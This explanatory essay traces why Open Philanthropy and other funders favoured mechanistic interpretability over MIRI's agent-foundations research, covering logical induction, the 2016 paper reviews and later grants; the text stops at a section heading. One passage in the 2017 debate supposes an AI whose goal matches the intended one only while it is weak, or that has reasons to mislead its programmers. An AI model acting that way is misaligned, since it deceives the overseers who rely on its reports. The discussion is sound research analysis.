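# Why AI safety funders favored interpretability over agent foundations and other theory-heavy research

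## The two kinds of research and who pays for them

AI safety research is technical work to ensure that advanced artificial intelligence does what people want and does not cause a catastrophe. Philanthropic donors have paid for a large part of it. Since about 2016, the largest donors have put a growing share of their money into experiments on neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A prominent branch of that work is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the inside of a trained network to try to work out the algorithms it has learned. Over the same period, a shrinking share went to agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and stay aligned, largely independent of how it is built. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and it is aligned if it reliably pursues goals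 that are good for people.

### Agent foundations

The agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 under another name and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) argues that good behaviour in trials is weak evidence about a system smarter than its designers, because the system will meet situations that nobody tested and may find plans that nobody imagined. Designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and why this system should solve it. The paper argues that work on the first question can begin before such systems exist, although the second has to wait until they do.

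MIRI compares its theoretical work to early work on chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. MIRI wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, and it called the core of the project highly reliable agent design (HRAD). The wider agenda also includes agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and ways of specifying good goals.

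One HRAD problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that would take too much computation to check, rather than about unobserved facts such as how a coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit can reason that there are ten candidates, that nothing favours any of them, and that their probabilities must add up to 1, so each has a probability of 1/10. A ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true would then be worth 10 cents.

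Standard probability theory doesn't allow the answer 1/10. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is a 7, then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and since Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, Pr(φ) must also be 1. If the digit is something else, the same argument gives the negation of φ probability 1, so Pr(φ) = 0. The only way to learn which value is right is to compute the digit. The problem extends beyond pi, because a coherent set of probabilities must assign probability 1 to the output of any computation that eventually stops, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*. A computer can find the 87,653rd digit quickly, but other digits are so remote that no machine will ever reach them. An agent trying to foresee the consequences of a complicated plan is in much the same position.

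The first of these two papers, "Logical Induction," treats probabilities as market prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. As a slow theorem-prover gradually settles some of the statements, traders (programs that decide what to buy and sell in a reasonable amount of computing time) look for mispriced shares. The prices must not let any such trader earn unlimited profits while risking only a finite sum.

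This is enough to get the sensible answer about pi. If the market kept charging 15 cents for "this digit is a 7" for later and later digits, a trader could sell a share in each, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average of 5 cents per share indefinitely. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided there is no efficient way to predict the digits. The price for each digit still moves to $0 or $1 once the prover gets to that digit.

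The MIRI team proved that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm merges all efficient traders into one, capping their budgets and giving them ever smaller weights. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain stays below a dollar, so no single trader in the mixture can profit without limit. The team had collected seventeen properties from the earlier literature that a good reasoner under logical uncertainty ought to have. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them, and ten more followed. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the result the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". But Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they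 prove that no computable formula can give a general bound on how long the guarantees take to hold.

Decision theory, another HRAD problem, is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The usual method is to imagine each action, work out what would follow, and pick the one with the best result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can fail for an agent that reasons about its own source code. In its example, the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the 5 yields *x*, and taking the 10 yields *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5, and otherwise the 10.

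An agent that proved the absurd statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0" would take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

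Copies of an agent also cause problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent playing against an exact copy of itself. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy will make the same move.

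Reasoning about more capable successors is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that improves itself, or builds a better agent, has to judge whether the result is trustworthy. It cannot check what the successor would do in every case, since if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to argue in general terms, and the natural argument is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons in much the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore has no straightforward way to justify trusting a successor that uses the same one.

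All of these arise because a real agent is part of the world it is trying to model. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside her environment. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, whereas textbook Bayesian reasoning starts from a full list of hypotheses and rules out the wrong ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers, and nobody has an equally clear theory of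 agents that, like Emmy, are part of their environment.

### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a typical image network, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on if it is positive. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody wrote the procedure that the finished network carries out. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that procedure is.

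*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the photograph-classifying network InceptionV1, gave the field much of its vocabulary. A feature is something the network represents internally, such as an edge, a wheel or a floppy ear. Mathematically, it is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them.

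One of their findings is a neuron that detects cars by combining features from earlier layers, responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Another circuit detects dog heads. Over several layers, it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a final set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. Claims like these imply specific predictions. If the account of the car detector is right, cutting its connections to the wheel feature should weaken its response to cars in a predictable way, and anyone can check this by editing the weights.

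Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They traced part of the problem to the car circuit. In the layer after the dedicated car detector, the network spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and their explanation is that it lets a network use fewer neurons, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They regarded polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to the whole programme.

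### How the two differ

| | Agent foundations | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | An idealized reasoner, often with no practical limit on computing time | A particular trained network |
| Output | Definitions, theorems and statements of open problems | Accounts of features and circuits, and tools for finding them |
| Who can check a result | Specialists in logic and theoretical computer science | Anyone with the network's weights and the means to rerun the experiment |
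| Dependence on how AI is built | Slight, by design | Heavy |

A correct proof doesn't show whether the theorem will help anybody build a safe system, and few people can judge that. Aaronson called MIRI's *Logical Induction* a "major 130-page paper" in *Stuff That's Happened*, a post on his theoretical computer science blog. When Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, examined MIRI's work in 2016, it struggled to find outsiders qualified to judge it, and those it found were mostly unimpressed.

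Interpretability had gaps too. Olah and colleagues conceded that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about what a whole model will do, and that in 2020 their field had no agreed way of evaluating research. Still, an outsider could test its claims one circuit at a time, so a grantmaker could examine some results before the programme as a whole had succeeded or failed. This probably mattered a good deal to funders.

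Theoretical work like Soares and Fallenstein's may never apply to the systems that companies actually build. They chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to face, whether it came in ten years or a hundred. They called these problems tractable, meaning concrete enough to work on at once. Funders usually use the word for a stricter test, which is how much progress extra money can be expected to buy. Interpretability starts from the systems that companies build, but a finding about one network may not hold for the next. Olah and colleagues suspected that similar features and circuits recur across networks, but described their evidence as anecdotal.

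### The funders and their grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money, and by 2025 its AI safety grants came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 and runs grant rounds with money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It makes small grants, of roughly $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects, so it suits theorists with no institution.

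AI laboratories pay for safety research mainly by employing the people who do it. *Zoom In* had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI, and salaries like theirs do not appear in lists of grants. Governments contribute through science agencies and through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

The form of a grant affects how much one can infer from it about the funder's research preferences. General support goes to an organization, whose managers decide how to spend it. A funder may give it out of confidence in the people, or in recognition of past work, while doubting the research. In a call for proposals, the funder describes the research it wants and chooses among the projects submitted. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals on interpretability in 2021, it was expressing a preference about research topics. It is much harder to infer such a preference from its $500,000 grant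 to MIRI in 2016. MIRI had announced that July, in *New paper* (2016), that about half of its time would go to a new agenda on machine learning systems, so funding MIRI no longer meant funding only agent foundations.

The decline of agent foundations was also relative. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, when few other people worked on AI risk full-time. Total funding has since grown so much that a topic's share can fall while the amount it receives rises. In a hypothetical case, a topic whose share fell from 20% of $10 million to 2% of $400 million would receive $8 million instead of $2 million. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that funders stopped funding theorists, but it does raise the question of why the largest funders put most of their new money elsewhere as their budgets grew.

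## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety when it considered funding MIRI in 2016. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and wanted to grow. Nate Soares, then its executive director, said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop putting extra time into fundraising. One option was a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. To decide, Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research directly, and it published a long account of the attempt.

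### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. All five were in highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with systems that reason about their own reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because the money would go towards hiring and it wanted to know what an extra researcher would produce. It also wanted to avoid older work to which Paul Christiano, one of its judges, might have contributed.

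Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, was one of four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two advisors read each of the four results that existed as papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained what each group would assess. The outsiders would assess the papers as computer science, judging how new and difficult the results were and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. The advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

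MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, wrote reviews after hearing a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. At the end, the advisors and the Open Philanthropy staff responsible for the decision met for a day to compare their impressions.

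### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. The advisors estimated that an intelligent graduate student with no supervisor might produce roughly the same amount of research in one to three years, and they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

Of the three papers covered in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, fared worst. It presents an algorithm for predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. The algorithm's predictions eventually become as good as the best possible ones, provided that an ideal predictor is among those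 it can consult. One outside reviewer thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two for a correct write-up, and found gaps in the central proof. The same reviewer thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was what to do without enough of it.

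*Inductive Coherence* also got a cool reception. It describes a program that refines its probabilities for mathematical statements the longer it runs, while respecting the logical relations between them. An outside reviewer pointed out that the program's running time grows doubly exponentially. Someone who had to stop it early probably could not tell how far the current estimate was from the final one. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He saw the result as progress mainly because the program was computable, unlike earlier theories of ideal reasoning.

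The clear exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a logic in which computers check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets it reason about a chain of programs, each of which checks proofs about the next. The possible length of the chain depends on how strong an axiom the user assumes. A self-updating system might need something like this before installing a new version of itself. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a self-updating program.

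Even this paper did not persuade the advisors that the agenda would make AI safer. One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. Real agents would probably rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped, the advisor reasoned, so obstacles for theorem-provers might never affect them. The advisors did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, though some thought that solutions would help if found. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, within 20 years.

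The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* gave two examples of what better research would look like. The first concerned AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it rates a position as a certain win, it should give the same rating to any position from which it can move there. This kind of consistency is a counterpart of logical coherence, and the advisor expected that researchers could easily prove stronger results about it than MIRI had proved in the abstract setting. The second example concerned Q-learning, a standard method for training systems by reward, which systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers had recently found a correction, called double Q-learning, which improved the performance of real systems.

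Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, but he thought machine learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would neglect. He also doubted that heuristics made the theory irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates an unsound method will probably not work well either. He attributed the disagreement to two judgments. Compared with the advisors, he thought it would be much harder to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first. A reviewer could not check either judgment by reading the papers.

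### MIRI's predictions and the value of the verdict

Before any reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that outside reviewers would judge each paper "bad", "meh" or "good", but warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | Outside reviewers' response | Published ratings by advisors, as safety research |
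|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Favourable (one reviewer) | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unexcited (two reviewers) | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Critical (two reviewers) | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |
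| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed, including the advisors' reviews | None |

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the difficulty these predictions raised. MIRI had said that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the verdict was weak evidence about progress. Suppose reviewers had an 80% chance of being unimpressed if MIRI had made real progress, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. Someone who started with a 50% credence that MIRI had made real progress would drop only to about 46% after a negative verdict. But the accurate forecast doesn't count in MIRI's favour either, since a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same one.

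Some of the forecasts were wrong. Soares gave the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, and it received the best review. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. An outside reviewer came close, writing that the proofs did not establish it but could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. A single 10% event proves little, but the favourable review suggests that an outsider could recognize good work when it resembled work in an existing field. The Fallenstein and Kumar paper resembled work on building proof-checking software, while logical uncertainty had no comparable field.

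The outside reviewers had to estimate how long somebody else would need to derive each result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, objected to using difficulty as a measure of value. In comments that Soares included with his own, Yudkowsky argued that the techniques that would really be useful in a safe AI would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think them obvious. He thought a result that looked hard was more likely a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is a reasonable point about hindsight, but it would leave a funder with very little evidence. If useful results look easy and useless ones may look easy too, a funder can tell them apart only by a later record of solved problems. Soares expected that such a record would make MIRI's mathematical intuitions easier to judge.

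Reading the papers one by one was also a problem. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling alone. The first gives a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the second gives a way to learn from patterns, such as how often a digit turns up in pi. MIRI was interested in them because it had discovered that the simplest ways of doing the two things did not fit together. Soares had counted the papers as a single result when he listed MIRI's best work. His list also included a paper on a problem in game theory, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which he gave a better than 40% chance of getting a "good" from outsiders. It was not among the five papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

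In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It added that it was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers had been steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction. This was a fair complaint about the verdict on progress, since no outside reviewer had seen logical induction.

The verdict on relevance is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Whether future AI would reason in the way MIRI's theorems describe is largely a question about AI, on which the advisors were well placed to have a view. Dewey, with his 100 hours, also had far more time than the reviewers to hear MIRI's case, and Open Philanthropy still came away unconvinced that the research was valuable. But it called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative" and noted that some advisors thought versions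 of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued well.

### The shortage of qualified judges

A good judge of this work needed to know mathematical logic, machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, and hardly anybody knew all three. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper because so few people had the right background. The advisors knew the arguments about risk, but Open Philanthropy's collection of the reviews shows that both advisors who reviewed that paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The advisor on *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood and misjudged the result. An outside reviewer of the same paper wrote that its authors had "no real computer science sensibilities", but asked readers to take this with a huge grain of salt, having only glanced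 at MIRI's other papers.

Christiano was probably the closest to a fully qualified judge. He had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how the work could help. But people who already find a subject promising may also be more likely to spend years on it. With only one advisor who had thought about the topics for that long, Open Philanthropy could not tell these explanations apart.

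Olah and Amodei later became prominent backers of interpretability. Olah was first author on *Zoom In* and went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic, the AI company that he, Amodei and others founded in 2021 and that Amodei runs. Their later work is not a good reason to conclude that they marked MIRI down as a competitor. The review did not compare MIRI with interpretability, and Open Philanthropy did not invite proposals on interpretability until five years later. Readers also cannot tell which comments are Olah's or Amodei's, because the published reviews are anonymous and only three of the four advisors allowed publication. The outside reviewers, who had no obvious stake in the matter, were at least as critical of the two logical uncertainty papers.

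The later careers fit an outlook the panel already had in 2016. As MIRI noted at the time, all four advisors had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on safety problems in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding related work. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it and its advisors had an intuition that safety research does best when it stays close to cutting-edge machine learning, and it listed MIRI's lack of hands-on experience in that field as a reservation about the grant. The judges' preference for work close to machine learning therefore came partly from views they held before the review, and a panel with more logicians might have weighed the same papers differently.

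### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. It thought any yearly sum from nothing to $1.5 million was defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. This was close to what it expected to give good, but not the very best, academic groups in the area. It chose the sum partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

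Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the reviewed papers. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support in recognition. It had also helped other researchers and organizations get started. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to look for ways those approaches could fail. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

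Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about its verdict was itself a reason to give MIRI a grant. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, because universities and government agencies were less likely to pay for it than for most other work that Open Philanthropy might support. But further support in two years would probably require a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate" case for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Interpretability had an advantage over theoretical work because it was easier for outsiders to assess.

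### The grants after the review

In October 2017, sooner than it had expected, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger renewal of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It attributed the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, was well regarded in machine learning generally, and was rated outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

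Open Philanthropy remained sceptical about the research because of the balance of its advisors' opinions, but one expert's enthusiasm gave it better grounds to believe that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert is thin evidence that a research programme works, particularly if a funder has looked for such a person for some time, but a nontrivial chance can be enough for a funder willing to pay for long shots. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not usually make such a grant on the strength of a review alone, and that MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views and past work still counted in MIRI's favour. It had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

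Two more grants followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, which MIRI (2020) described as a two-year grant and its largest to date.

| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
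| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Staff judgment after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | Praise for logical induction; aim of funding half the budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | Committee's combined judgments |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | Committee's combined judgments |

The four grants add up to about $14.6 million, all of it for MIRI as an organization. Because the grant periods overlap, the yearly averages understate MIRI's funding at some points. MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 one came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives that foundation's share of the 2020 grant as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to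 come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders made up the difference.

There is no clear sign of a later general grant. In 2025, the related grants that Open Philanthropy listed beside its 2019 award included none after 2020, though the list may have been incomplete. A $50,000 grant in November 2020 went through MIRI but was for AI Impacts, a project on strategic questions about AI, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020). MIRI had less need of money in the years that followed, because support in 2020 and 2021 had spared it from running a fundraiser for six years (MIRI, 2025). In early 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The announcement names Moskovitz,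 not Coefficient Giving, as the donor, and by then MIRI worked mainly on public communication and governance, so the gift is not evidence of renewed interest in agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI, the main organization working on agent foundations, rose after the critical review. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had turned down a grant of $1.5 million a year, and by 2020 it was providing nearly three times as much. Yet in both 2019 and 2020 it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it left the size of the grant to a committee. The larger grants thus reflect continued confidence in MIRI as an organization and a willingness to bet on unusual work, more than a higher opinion of agent foundations.

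## The 2017 argument that the theory would not fit deep learning

The 2016 reviewers had mostly judged individual papers. By July 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had published a memo on the broader question of whether highly reliable agent design would help anyone build a safe AI, even if it succeeded on its own terms. He posted the memo, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Nate Soares and others replied. Colleagues and MIRI had already raised many objections, but Dewey published an imperfect version instead of revising it indefinitely, and warned that parts of it were very likely mistaken.

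### The case for the research

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it thought HRAD was so important. The version he found most compelling, which he worded with Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
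2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

Designers who lack such a description will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, so they should find a description first. Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science. Maxwell, Einstein and Turing had worked on things that seemed to lack a proper explanation and made discoveries that nobody could have predicted, and HRAD might lead to similar discoveries about AI.

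In his comments under the memo, Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the third premise. He thought there were many small-looking mistakes a team could make early on that would leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program copying text continues until it reaches the zero, so if the zero is missing, or the text is longer than the space set aside for it, the program continues into whatever comes next in memory. Decades later, this is still a major source of security flaws.

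Soares did not think that AI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely result in a system that didn't work. He also thought it likely that the system would be visibly misaligned and the team would fail to fix it in any reasonable time. This claim is more modest than Dewey's third premise and easier to believe.

Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems. He wrote that MIRI worked on basic questions because it expected the answers to help with many failures at once. For example, any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty, so understanding how it does this should make it easier to check that the system is working towards the right goals. The example puzzled Dewey because it didn't involve an easily foreseen failure, and Soares had just said that MIRI often focused on those. MIRI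 replied that a system might choose extreme solutions that its designers never wanted, pursue a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak, or have reasons to mislead its programmers. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with all of these failures, but did not expect each open problem to correspond to one of them.

Basic theory often does help in this way, but a funder can much more easily check whether a proposed remedy works on a particular failure than whether a theory is making AI easier to understand in general.

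Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar models were unsatisfying, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned, but he doubted that HRAD would provide one.

### Whether the theory would apply

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for axioms that would fully describe each aspect of reasoning, such as handling uncertainty, and that were desirable in themselves or because of what followed from them. He put the chance that such descriptions would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark after the number.

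His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one. The closest things to HRAD were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method that AIXI uses, and neither seemed to have helped in these ways. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might also inspire people, but that was a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

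Soares found the point about precedents reasonable. He suggested that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through a tree of possible actions. His own examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers can use this kind of theory to tell which formal tools fit a problem and whether they are making progress. MIRI (2015), an essay that Soares cited, similarly argues that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks even without a formal understanding of probability, but would have lacked the tools to understand their own algorithms.

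These are good examples, but they don't completely describe a reasoner. Probability theory lets an engineer score a network's predictions without describing how the network arrives at them. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. They can write a requirement such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it" and check the design against it, while using other methods for things like memory use. If HRAD was going to produce partial tools like this, Dewey asked for too much when he looked for complete descriptions that had fixed real systems. He could still have asked for one partial tool from HRAD that had worked on a real system, and Soares's reply didn't offer one.

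In the comments, Dewey suggested that HRAD might help explain how systems like AlphaGo fail. AlphaGo deals with a kind of logical uncertainty, because the rules of Go determine the result of best play from any position, but nobody can compute it. Dewey thought that attempts to apply complete descriptions to real systems were the most likely way for his 25% estimate to go up.

Dewey also worried about computing power. Even a restricted version of AIXI that considers only short, fast hypotheses needs a vast amount of it (Yudkowsky 2015). Engineers would have to use approximations, and these might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Dewey admitted that he had gathered no evidence on this question. Even if somebody managed to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might be too remote from the network's actual workings to show how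 it could fail.

All these problems would be worse if advanced AI arrived soon, because it would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. A large part of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look different.

### The lack of support among AI researchers

Few AI researchers strongly advocated HRAD, and the 2016 reviewers had mostly been unimpressed. Dewey took this as evidence against it, since he would have expected a reasonable number of outsiders to recognize good basic science even in an unfamiliar style. He granted that MIRI's position outside academia and its different writing style might put some people off. But other parts of MIRI's agenda had attracted researchers. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and his centre at Berkeley was publishing on value specification and on systems that tolerate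 human error. So MIRI's isolation probably wasn't the main reason HRAD had so little support.

Dewey himself gave the best counterexample, MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. Yet it had few advocates among philosophers in general, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't excuse HRAD in the same way because he knew of no similar group of AI experts who had studied it closely and been impressed. Open Philanthropy's larger grant that October was less of a reversal than it looks, because the machine learning researcher whose praise for logical induction led to it was an expert of this kind.

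### The alternative: learning to reason from humans

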